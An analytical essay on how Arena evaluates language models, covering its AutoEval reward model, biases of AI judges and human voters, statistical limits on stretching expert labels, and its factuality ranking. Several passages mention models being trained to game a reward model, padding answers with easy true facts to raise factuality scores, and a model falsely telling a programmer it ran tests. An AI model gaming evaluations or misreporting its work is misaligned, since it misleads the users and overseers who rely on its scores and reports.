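Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score every model released after that. It then compared these scores with the scores from human votes. The rank correlation was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores were well within the margins of error of the human ones.

A correlation of 0.98 is easier to reach if the models differ widely. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 60 points, AutoEval's ratings could typically be off by about 12 points and still reach 0.98. Arena's head-to-head results, from more than 40 models, are more informative than the correlation.

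| Gap in human-voted scores | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model | How often AutoEval puts the pair in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 points | Above 52.2% | 100% |
| More than 10 points | Above 51.4% | Over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | Below 50.7% | Human votes can't separate the pair either |

The 90% figure presumably applies to pairs of models with gaps between 10 and 15 points. Forty-one models make 820 pairs, and if most were far apart, AutoEval could get nearly all the close pairs wrong and still be right on over 90% of all pairs.

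These are good results, and they support using AutoEval as Arena suggests, to pick out promising models before a full test with human voters. AutoEval is less useful for deciding which model is first. Arena's top ten models in November 2026 were within 26 points of one another. If they were evenly spaced, only 10 of their 45 pairs would be more than 15 points apart.

The test also covers at most three months of changes in voters' tastes, because Arena announced AutoEval three months after the training data ended. Arena was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in fast scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue a month before the announcement.

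Arena calls the gap in human-voted scores the "true performance gap". The test shows that AutoEval predicts how voters will score a new model. It doesn't check whether the answers were correct, so a reward model does better on it if it misses the same errors that voters miss.

### Why the reward model predicts votes better than AI judges do

Arena says its text reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro do as judges. It says many prompts are hard and the competing models are strong, so often neither answer is better in every respect. Arena found that AI judges struggle to choose in those cases, while the reward model still predicts what people prefer.

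Arena doesn't give the accuracy of either rater, or say whether 8–10% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. If the AI judges correctly predicted 60% of decisive votes, the reward model would predict 65–66% if the difference is relative and 68–70% if it is in percentage points.

A gain of that size could matter a lot, since guessing already gets half of the decisive votes right. In an even two-way choice, 60% agreement is 20% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and 69% is 38% of the way. Norman (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that correcting for chance lowered their agreement figures on MT-Bench by 33 to 41 percentage points. Perfect prediction is also impossible when people disagree. If 65 out of 100 people would prefer the first answer, the best possible predictor is right about 65% of the time.

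One explanation for the reward model's advantage is that votes contain information about quality that AI judges miss. Suppose a visitor asks for a note to a grieving colleague. An AI judge may find both drafts clear and appropriate, while most people notice that one is cold. If this explanation is right, the reward model would have learned something about good writing from the millions of votes it was trained on.

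The other explanation is that voters have consistent preferences unrelated to quality, and the reward model has learned them. If voters can't follow two long proofs, they might usually pick the one with clear headings and a confident summary. A model that learned this habit would predict their votes very well, while a judge that tried to check the proofs would predict them badly.

The reward model's design gives some reason to suspect the second explanation on the hardest prompts. It scores each answer separately, so it can't find an error by noticing where two answers disagree, as a voter can. Unless it is better than GPT-5 at checking a proof, its advantage on these prompts probably comes from something other than correctness, though that could still be a real virtue such as clarity.

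Votes are consistent enough to train on. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on 5 million votes, combined with explicit scoring rules, had lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on its text-to-image leaderboard. This doesn't settle whether voters can still judge frontier models, because a picture has no correct answer and pleasing people may be most of what users want from an image generator.

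Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by looking at battles where the reward model and a strong AI judge disagree, using prompts with a known answer and pairs in which exactly one response is right. If the reward model picked the right response in well over half of these disagreements, it would have learned something about correctness that the judge lacks, whereas a share well under half would mean it was following taste at the expense of correctness. About 400 disagreements would give a margin of error of five percentage points. Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers for a similar reason. Earlier studies on subjective tasks couldn't show whether AI judges favoured their own answers out of bias or because those answers were better.

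For open-ended prompts, researchers could use a different test: rewrite both answers to the same length, layout and tone, have specialists confirm that the content is unchanged, and collect new votes. If the reward model no longer predicted votes better than the AI judges did, its advantage had come from presentation. The results may well differ between a condolence note and a proof, so a single average for all prompts would not be very helpful.

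### What fitting a judge to votes can correct

Recalibration can remove an AI judge's own bias, but it leaves the voters' bias in place. Suppose that a judge's estimate of one model's lead over another has two parts, and so does the voters':

judge's lead = difference in quality + judge's bias

voters' lead = difference in quality + voters' bias

Fitting the judge to the votes subtracts the difference between their estimates, which is the judge's bias minus the voters' bias. This leaves the difference in quality plus the voters' bias, so a perfectly recalibrated judge has the same bias as the voters.

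If model A beats model B by 10 rating points in quality but trails by 20 in appeal (whatever wins votes without making an answer better), voters will rate A 10 points below B. The table shows how recalibration affects two AI judges in this example.

| A's lead over B | Judge with a strong bias against A | Judge with a slight bias towards A |
|---|---|---|
| In quality | +10 | +10 |
| Added by the judge's bias | −60 | +5 |
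| Before recalibration | −50 | +15 |
| After recalibration | −10 | −10 |

The first judge improves a lot, with its error falling from 60 points to 20, but it still ranks the models in the wrong order. The second judge starts with the right order and ends with the wrong one. Nobody could tell from the votes alone which of these had happened, because both judges end up in full agreement with the crowd.

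More votes make the wrong order look more certain. With A 10 points behind, B should win 51.4% of their battles.

| Decisive votes between A and B | Margin of error for the lead | Chance that B wins more votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±68 points | 57% |
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 81% |
| 5,000 | ±10 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | ±7 points | 99.8% |

After 100 votes, a reader would rightly regard the two models as tied, but after 10,000 the leaderboard would show the worse model clearly ahead. An automated rater can produce thousands of votes in an hour, so readers would become confident in the wrong ranking much sooner.

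*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge* (2026) describes the same problem in an experiment that used a limited number of AI judgments to find the best models in a group. Choosing the most informative comparisons without correcting the judge's bias raised the share of top models found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting the bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

Style control could remove only the part of the 20 points that comes from length and formatting.

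A correction that works for old models may also fail for a new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the same calibration may not suit both. If voters like a new model's humour and the reward model's training data included nothing similar, the new model's score will start too low. Arena's test on more than 40 new models is reassuring, at least for models that resemble those released in mid-2026.

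### How far a judge can stretch a small set of correct labels

If votes pass on the voters' bias, a leaderboard could calibrate its judge with expert labels instead. Expert labels are expensive, so the hope is that a few hundred of them, combined with thousands of cheap AI verdicts, will be as useful as thousands of expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this saves few expert labels when the judge is no better than the model it is judging.

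They first show that an uncorrected judge can score a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model X answers the same 80 correctly plus five more, and model Y answers the same 80 correctly plus 15 more. X disagrees with the judge only on its five extra correct answers, so it scores 95. Y disagrees on 15, so it scores 85 even though it got more questions right.

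A judge's accuracy doesn't prevent this. If a judge agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time, its estimate of a model's score can be off by 10 percentage points in either direction, so two models would have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee the right order. The leading models usually differ by a few points at most, so guaranteeing their order would require agreement above 99%. Random errors do much less harm. When Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong label at random, it ranked models on an exam almost perfectly.

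The standard remedy is prediction-powered inference, a statistical method whose first author, Anastasios Angelopoulos, is a co-founder of Arena. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers from a new model and accepts 80%. Experts and the judge both mark a further 500, of which the judge accepts 82% and the experts 76%. The judge is evidently six points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 74%. In symbols:

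estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert − judge) on the small set

Errors in the judge's marks no longer push the estimate in a particular direction, but the correction itself rests on only 500 answers and inherits their sampling error. A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when its marks are poor. With unlimited AI verdicts, the expert labels are then worth this many times their actual number:

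1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when the prompts are a random sample and each mark is either right or wrong.

The only condition in their main theorem is that the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. Then ρ² can't exceed one half, so the AI verdicts can at most double the value of the expert labels, however many verdicts there are.

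The limit arises because the evaluation has to find a strong model's few errors, and a judge that makes as many errors itself can also reject many right answers. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, the judge might grade 900 of those answers correctly. In the best case, it catches all 100 wrong answers and its 100 mistakes are all right answers that it rejects, so only half of its 200 rejections are deserved. This gives a ρ² of 0.44, so 500 expert labels would be worth 900. They would be worth about 820 if the judge were equally likely to misgrade right and wrong answers.

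The proof starts by writing ρ² in terms of three quantities: how often the model is right, how often the judge agrees with the correct label, and how often the judge catches a wrong answer. Dorner and colleagues hold the first two fixed and use calculus to find the value of the third that maximises ρ². The maximum always occurs when the judge catches either none of the wrong answers or all of them. If it catches none, ρ² never exceeds one ninth. If it catches all of them, the highest values occur when the judge agrees with the correct labels exactly as often as the model is right. Calling that shared rate x, they get

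ρ² = (2x − 1) / (2x)

This is 0.44 when x is 0.9 and approaches one half as x approaches 1.

In practice the savings were usually smaller. The researchers tested leading models of 2024 as judges on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when they judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge report probabilities helped a little, but the factor stayed below two when the judged model was about as good as the judge or better.

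Under the theorem, a judge can still save more than half of the labels in two cases. The first is when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program has a reliable set of tests. The second is when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator that is better at judging than the model is at the task. AutoEval, with its millions of votes, looks like an example of the second case, but those votes are not the correct labels that the theorem assumes.

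### When the labels are votes

Dorner and colleagues say their theory covers arena-style comparisons. In these, the "score" the method estimates is a model's win rate. The "correct" label for a battle is whatever the human rater chose, so any labels the method saves are human votes.

The condition for the factor of two usually fails, because the better of two leading models wins only slightly more than half of their battles. If it wins 55% of the time, the condition holds only for a reward model that correctly predicts fewer than 55% of the votes. The more general formula, 1 / (1 − ρ²), still applies, and the next table uses it for two evenly matched models and a reward model that predicts wins for either one equally well.

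| Share of individual votes predicted correctly | ρ² | What 1,000 human votes become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | About 1,040 |
| 70% | 0.16 | About 1,190 |
| 80% | 0.36 | About 1,560 |
| 85% | 0.49 | About 1,960 |

To double the value of the human votes, a rater would have to predict about 85% of them correctly, which is more than the 81% agreement between people in the 2023 study. AutoEval's fractional votes would raise the figures somewhat, but a guaranteed correction would still require many human votes on every new model.

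AutoEval is fast because it gives up that guarantee. On release day, it has no human votes on the new model, so it can't measure the reward model's error for that model. It assumes the error will be small because it was small for earlier models. The results since April 2026 make this assumption reasonable, but the theory doesn't guarantee it, particularly if a developer has trained its model to score well on a similar reward model. LMArena shares some of its data with developers, which makes such training easier.

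Using votes instead of correct labels also changes what the estimate approaches as data accumulate. It approaches the share of battles the model would win by crowd vote, including any it would win with convincing errors, rather than the model's accuracy.

Dorner and colleagues say that their results also apply to people who make biased judgments, such as poorly instructed crowd workers. Voters would then replace the AI judge, and experts would supply the correct labels. If voters were right 74% of the time, as on the mathematics prompts, and their mistakes favoured neither of two equally accurate models, ρ² would be 0.23. Adding unlimited votes to 500 battles marked by mathematicians would then help only as much as having mathematicians mark about 150 more.

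### Whether preference is the target or a stand-in

The two-bias account treats appeal as an error. Arena's founders could reject that premise, since they set out to measure preference itself. LMArena describes the leaderboard as "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer" and calls those preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex". On that view, model B in the example would deserve first place because people like its answers more, and a reward model that had learned a consistent taste would not be in error.

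ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*, a January 2026 article about research by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, reports two of the founders' reasons. Angelopoulos said that the world is moving away from letting experts have the final word on everything, and that people can have valuable opinions without a doctorate. Ion Stoica, another co-founder, said the team had asked experts to rate answers, but almost all of them replied that they had no time.

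Angelopoulos's point is strong for a birthday poem or the tone of an email, where no expert could overrule the person who asked. It is weaker when a vote depends on a false belief. Someone who picks an answer with the wrong drug dose, thinking it is right, would change their vote on learning the truth. So even if preference is the target, what people choose on the spot can differ from what they would choose if they knew about the errors. Arena can observe only the choices people make on the spot, and AutoEval predicts only those choices.

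The votes may also be unrepresentative. According to ZDNet Korea, the developers expected their users to be mainly AI enthusiasts and researchers. A reward model trained on those votes will reflect this group's preferences in every new score.

Many people who use the leaderboard treat preference as a measure of quality. ZDNet Korea reports that when Google's Demis Hassabis presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he announced that it was first in every LMArena ranking, presumably to show that the model was good and not only that visitors liked its answers. Builders of automated leaderboards make the same assumption when they validate their rankings against human judgments. *Decentralized Arena* (2026), which has language models judge one another, reports a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments across 66 models. Arena itself equates preference with quality only some of the time, as when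 its AutoEval announcement describes matching the human ranking as choosing "the better model".

Critics usually judge preference votes by this second standard. Surge AI, a data company that competes with Arena, objects that the leaderboard is "optimizing for what feels right, not what is right". This is a good objection to reading the scores as a measure of accuracy, but it doesn't refute Angelopoulos, who can reply that Arena never asked voters which answer was right.

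A third position is that preference is a valid measure only for some kinds of prompt. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of how language models handle decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess models on open-ended tasks. Its raters were experts, so the conclusion may not extend to anonymous visitors. The study also acknowledges that a second group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. A reward model could help with the second problem if it were trained on enough expert judgments.

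Stoica also co-authored *JudgeBench*, which criticises existing tests of AI judges for concentrating on agreement with human preferences. *JudgeBench* instead uses answer keys, for questions with a definite answer. This is compatible with relying on human votes to judge a poem, which has no answer key.

This third position fits the evidence best, because voters did well when they could check an answer or only had to say what they liked, and badly when an error was hard to see. It is difficult to put into practice, though, because many prompts call for answers that voters can judge well in some respects and badly in others. A tenant who asks for a firm but polite letter to a landlord is the best judge of its tone but may be a poor judge of whether it gets the law right. The tenant casts one vote for the whole letter, and the reward model is trained on that vote with no record of which part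 decided it.

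## Arena's factuality ranking: checking claims that voters do not check

A tenant who votes for a letter that gets the law wrong rewards a false answer. Surge AI, a data company that competes with Arena, says such votes are common. In December 2025, it reported that it disagreed with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it had analysed.

In one of Surge's examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the losing answer correctly said that they differ. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cake meant for the second would probably overflow the first. Surge thinks the voter chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident, though a single vote can't show that. In the thread *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, which jumploops started, one commenter pointed out that anyone could compare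 the two pans with craft paper. The voter probably made too little effort to check, as with many of the wrong choices on mathematics prompts.

The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't say who re-judged the votes, how the votes were chosen or whether they included ties. If all 500 votes named a winner, voters agreed with Surge 48% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance and far below the 73–83% agreement between voters and Berkeley experts in 2024. If many votes were ties, 48% would be less alarming, since people in the 2023 study agreed with each other only 63% of the time when ties counted. Some of the votes Surge calls "wrong" may also reflect differences in taste.

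Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells human ratings and training data to AI developers. It names Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies it has worked with. In May 2026 it launched a competing leaderboard, Antidote, on which doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts judge answers in their own fields. Surge AI says these raters check citations, run code and can spend hours on one answer. They use prompts from their own past work, and often already know how the problem turned out.

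One Antidote prompt asked how to repair dopamine receptors. An answer full of links to medical papers would have impressed most readers, but the raters opened the links and found that the papers were unrelated to the claims. Surge says Antidote measures which answer a person would still value a month later. Even a rater who knows how the original problem turned out hasn't spent a month following the new model's advice, so the rating is partly a prediction.

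Arena doesn't seem to have replied to Surge directly, but on 14 July 2026 it launched a ranking that addresses the same problem. Visitors can switch it on for the text leaderboard and for Search Arena, where models can search the web.

### From an answer to a factuality result

*Factuality in the Arena* (2026) describes how Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into atomic claims, single statements that are true or false by themselves. Arena keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. It would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." The claim about age was true in December 2024 and false in July 2026, so a checker also has to know when the model wrote it.

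Several search agents (AI models that can search the web) then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels, so that about 90% of the claims rated at 90% should be true.

Each answer's score is the average probability of its claims. An answer with claims rated at 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.15 averages 0.75. If the other answer makes two claims, rated at 0.96 and 0.94, it averages 0.95. A formula turns the gap into a result between 0 and 1:

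A's factuality result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's average − B's average) / T))

The constant T determines how much a gap counts. If T were 0.1, the first answer would get 0.12 and the second 0.88. Arena sets T so that the factuality results vary as much as human votes do. Most human votes pick a winner, so the factuality results have to be lopsided too. In the 2025 data, 72.5% of votes were decisive, and matching their variation would require a typical result of about 0.93 to 0.07. One false claim in a short answer can therefore probably shift most of the score to the other answer.

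Some answers make no checkable claims. If only one answer in a battle makes them, Arena records a tie when the claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false on the whole. If neither answer does, only the vote counts. A model that refuses to answer therefore cannot lose on factuality, and Arena relies on voters to penalize refusals.

Finally, Arena fits one score per model to the votes and the factuality results together, giving factuality a weight of 25%. For two models considered alone, this amounts to a weighted average:

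combined share = 0.75 × share of votes + 0.25 × share of factuality results

In early July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the ordinary text leaderboard with 1509 points and GPT-5.5 had 1481, according to TechCentral's *AI Barometer* (2026). With that lead, Claude would be expected to win 54% of the votes between them. The combined ranking weights votes at 75% and factuality at 25%, so GPT-5.5 would draw level if it won 62% of the factuality results (0.75 × 46 + 0.25 × 62 = 50). In general, a model that trails in votes draws level if its lead in factuality is three times as large.

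### Two million claims

Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Share of claims rated true | 87% | 89% |
| False claims per answer (calculated from the rows above) | About 0.65 | About 1 |

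Answers in Search Arena had a slightly lower error rate but more errors per answer, because they contained more claims. Someone who reads the whole answer would come away with more false beliefs, as well as more true ones.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their scores from votes. Voters may have overlooked errors, but they may also have noticed an error, such as a wrong date, and still preferred the more useful answer. Refusals could also weaken the correlation, because they contain no errors but rarely win votes. Arena did not report how often voters chose the less factual answer, which would test Surge's charge most directly.

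*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), an earlier analysis of Search Arena, split answers from about 7,000 battles into single facts and scored how well each answer covered the important ones. These scores had a significant correlation with the votes. Voters may therefore reward an answer for covering the important points without checking whether what it says about them is correct. This correlation isn't directly comparable with Arena's, which is between the scores of whole models.

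When Arena increased the weight on factuality, most of the models that voters liked best lost points. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Arena says that Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 "drop heavily", but it does not give these changes in points.

Scores in the ordinary ranking are so close that a moderate drop can move a model down many places. In the week before the launch, muse-spark-1.1 was sixth with 1490 points and ernie-5.1 was 30th with 1468, according to IT Home's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A model that won 60% of the votes against a typical opponent but only 47% of the factuality results would lose about 23 points. If the other models kept their scores, that loss would move it from sixth place to below 30th.

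Arena's findings may also help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 was well ahead of Grok 4.1 on expert prompts but not on general ones. Opus 4.5 was the most factual Claude Opus model until version 4.8, while the Grok 4.1 series was much less factual than an earlier Grok 4. Expert voters may have noticed errors that general voters missed. But this is only a plausible explanation, because Arena compared each model mainly with others from the same company and did not report factuality separately for expert prompts.

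Over time, vote scores also rose for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's flagship models became steadily more factual. The most factual Gemini models were still the 2.5 series, although Google had released several newer ones. Voters may still have been rewarding real improvements in writing, code or reasoning that a count of true claims does not measure.

### Automated checks that correct the voters

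In 2023, researchers decided whether to trust an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Arena's factuality ranking instead uses automated checks to correct people's votes. Sixteen days after releasing that ranking, Arena introduced AutoEval, which still uses human votes to calibrate an automated rater.

Arena's earlier score adjustments, such as style control, mostly used information from the votes themselves. In May 2026, LMArena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company they had just been chatting with. It added a term for each bias to the scoring model. The factuality ranking also takes into account whether claims are true, which the votes don't record. It can lower the score of a model that wins with plain, well-written falsehoods, which style control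 would not do.

Arena says it prioritises facts because people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know, and because models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind only partly supports the second reason, since people still did better than the AI assistant on the sentences where the assistant had the least confidence.

The verifiers also need a reference standard, and Arena uses a set of claims with verified labels. Arena doesn't say who labelled them. If people did, the ranking still depends on human judgment, but that of annotators who looked up the facts rather than visitors who said which answer they liked. Such labels are clearly a better standard than visitors' votes for claims with a definite answer.

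Arena could instead have shown the checks to voters before they voted. In February 2026 it was testing a Fact Checker that compares several models' opinions of each claim and displays a confidence percentage, but only in direct chats with one model (Arena, 2026). Voters who saw the percentages could decide whether an error mattered, but a wrong verdict could mislead them, as wrong verdicts misled people in the DeepMind experiment.

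### How good the verifiers are

Arena reports that it calibrated the verifiers, but not how often they are right. Calibration alone does not show that a verifier can tell true claims from false ones. About 87% of claims in Text Arena are true, so a verifier that gave every claim an 87% chance of being true would be well calibrated without distinguishing between them at all. To judge the system, readers would need to know what share of false claims it catches and what share of true claims it rejects, ideally for each subject.

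As models improve, a larger share of even a good verifier's rejections will be mistakes. For example, a verifier might catch 80% of false claims and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. If 87 of 100 claims are true, it rejects about ten false claims and four true ones, so roughly 30% of its rejections are mistakes. If models improve until 97 of 100 claims are true, it rejects about two false claims and five true ones, so about two thirds of its rejections are mistakes. This makes its rejections much less useful for comparing the best models.

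Searching more thoroughly won't prevent all of these mistakes. *EAVer* (2026), which trains a model to verify long answers, describes cases where a verifier found the evidence it needed but still gave the wrong verdict. Using several verifiers may not help much either, since strong models tend to make the same mistakes and a false claim repeated on many websites could mislead all of them.

### Errors that a web search can't find

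The factuality ranking should catch errors like the cake-pan claim. Another of Surge's examples is harder to catch. A visitor asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years, and the winning answer called this a thrilling challenge and offered a plan with sample portfolios. A verifier could look up the figures that the answer invented for real Indian companies. But it might not flag the plan itself, which is hopeless because of the return it promises, not because of any single fact.

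A proof can also cite five real theorems correctly and still fail because its fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Arena found that models were largely factual on mathematical tasks, but that result covers only the claims it could check, so it doesn't show that the models' arguments were valid. According to Arena's help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the ranking also excludes claims about the conversation itself. If a model tells a programmer that it ran all the tests when it ran none, the ranking doesn't count that falsehood, even though it may be the most harmful one in the answer.

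Another weakness of averaging is that every claim counts equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong publication date. Adding safe, obvious facts also raises the score without correcting any errors. An answer with one false claim among five scores about 80%, and adding five true claims raises that to 90%. If developers start training models for this ranking, some models may learn to pad their answers this way, and voters who like longer answers would not discourage it.

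Answers to legal and government questions were less factually accurate than answers in any other field Arena compared. People also find many legal answers hard to check, so an automated check could be especially valuable there. But websites can't settle every legal question. Whether a tenant should withhold rent, for example, may depend on the lease and on how a court reads it.

### The choice of 25%

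Arena chose the 25% weight rather than estimating it from data. It wanted a weight high enough that a factually unreliable model could not lead the ranking, but low enough to respect people's other preferences. This choice can affect the order of the leading models. In the earlier comparison with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 needed 62% of the factuality results to tie. It would need 86% at a weight of 10%, and 54% at a weight of 50%.

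Arena warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. It thinks people would prefer a much shorter answer that is entirely true over a helpful, detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. Someone planning a holiday would probably prefer the detailed answer, but someone asking about a drug interaction may well prefer the short one. Both see the same ranking, which uses a 25% weight. Arena's method would work with any weight, but at launch visitors could only turn the adjustment on or off.
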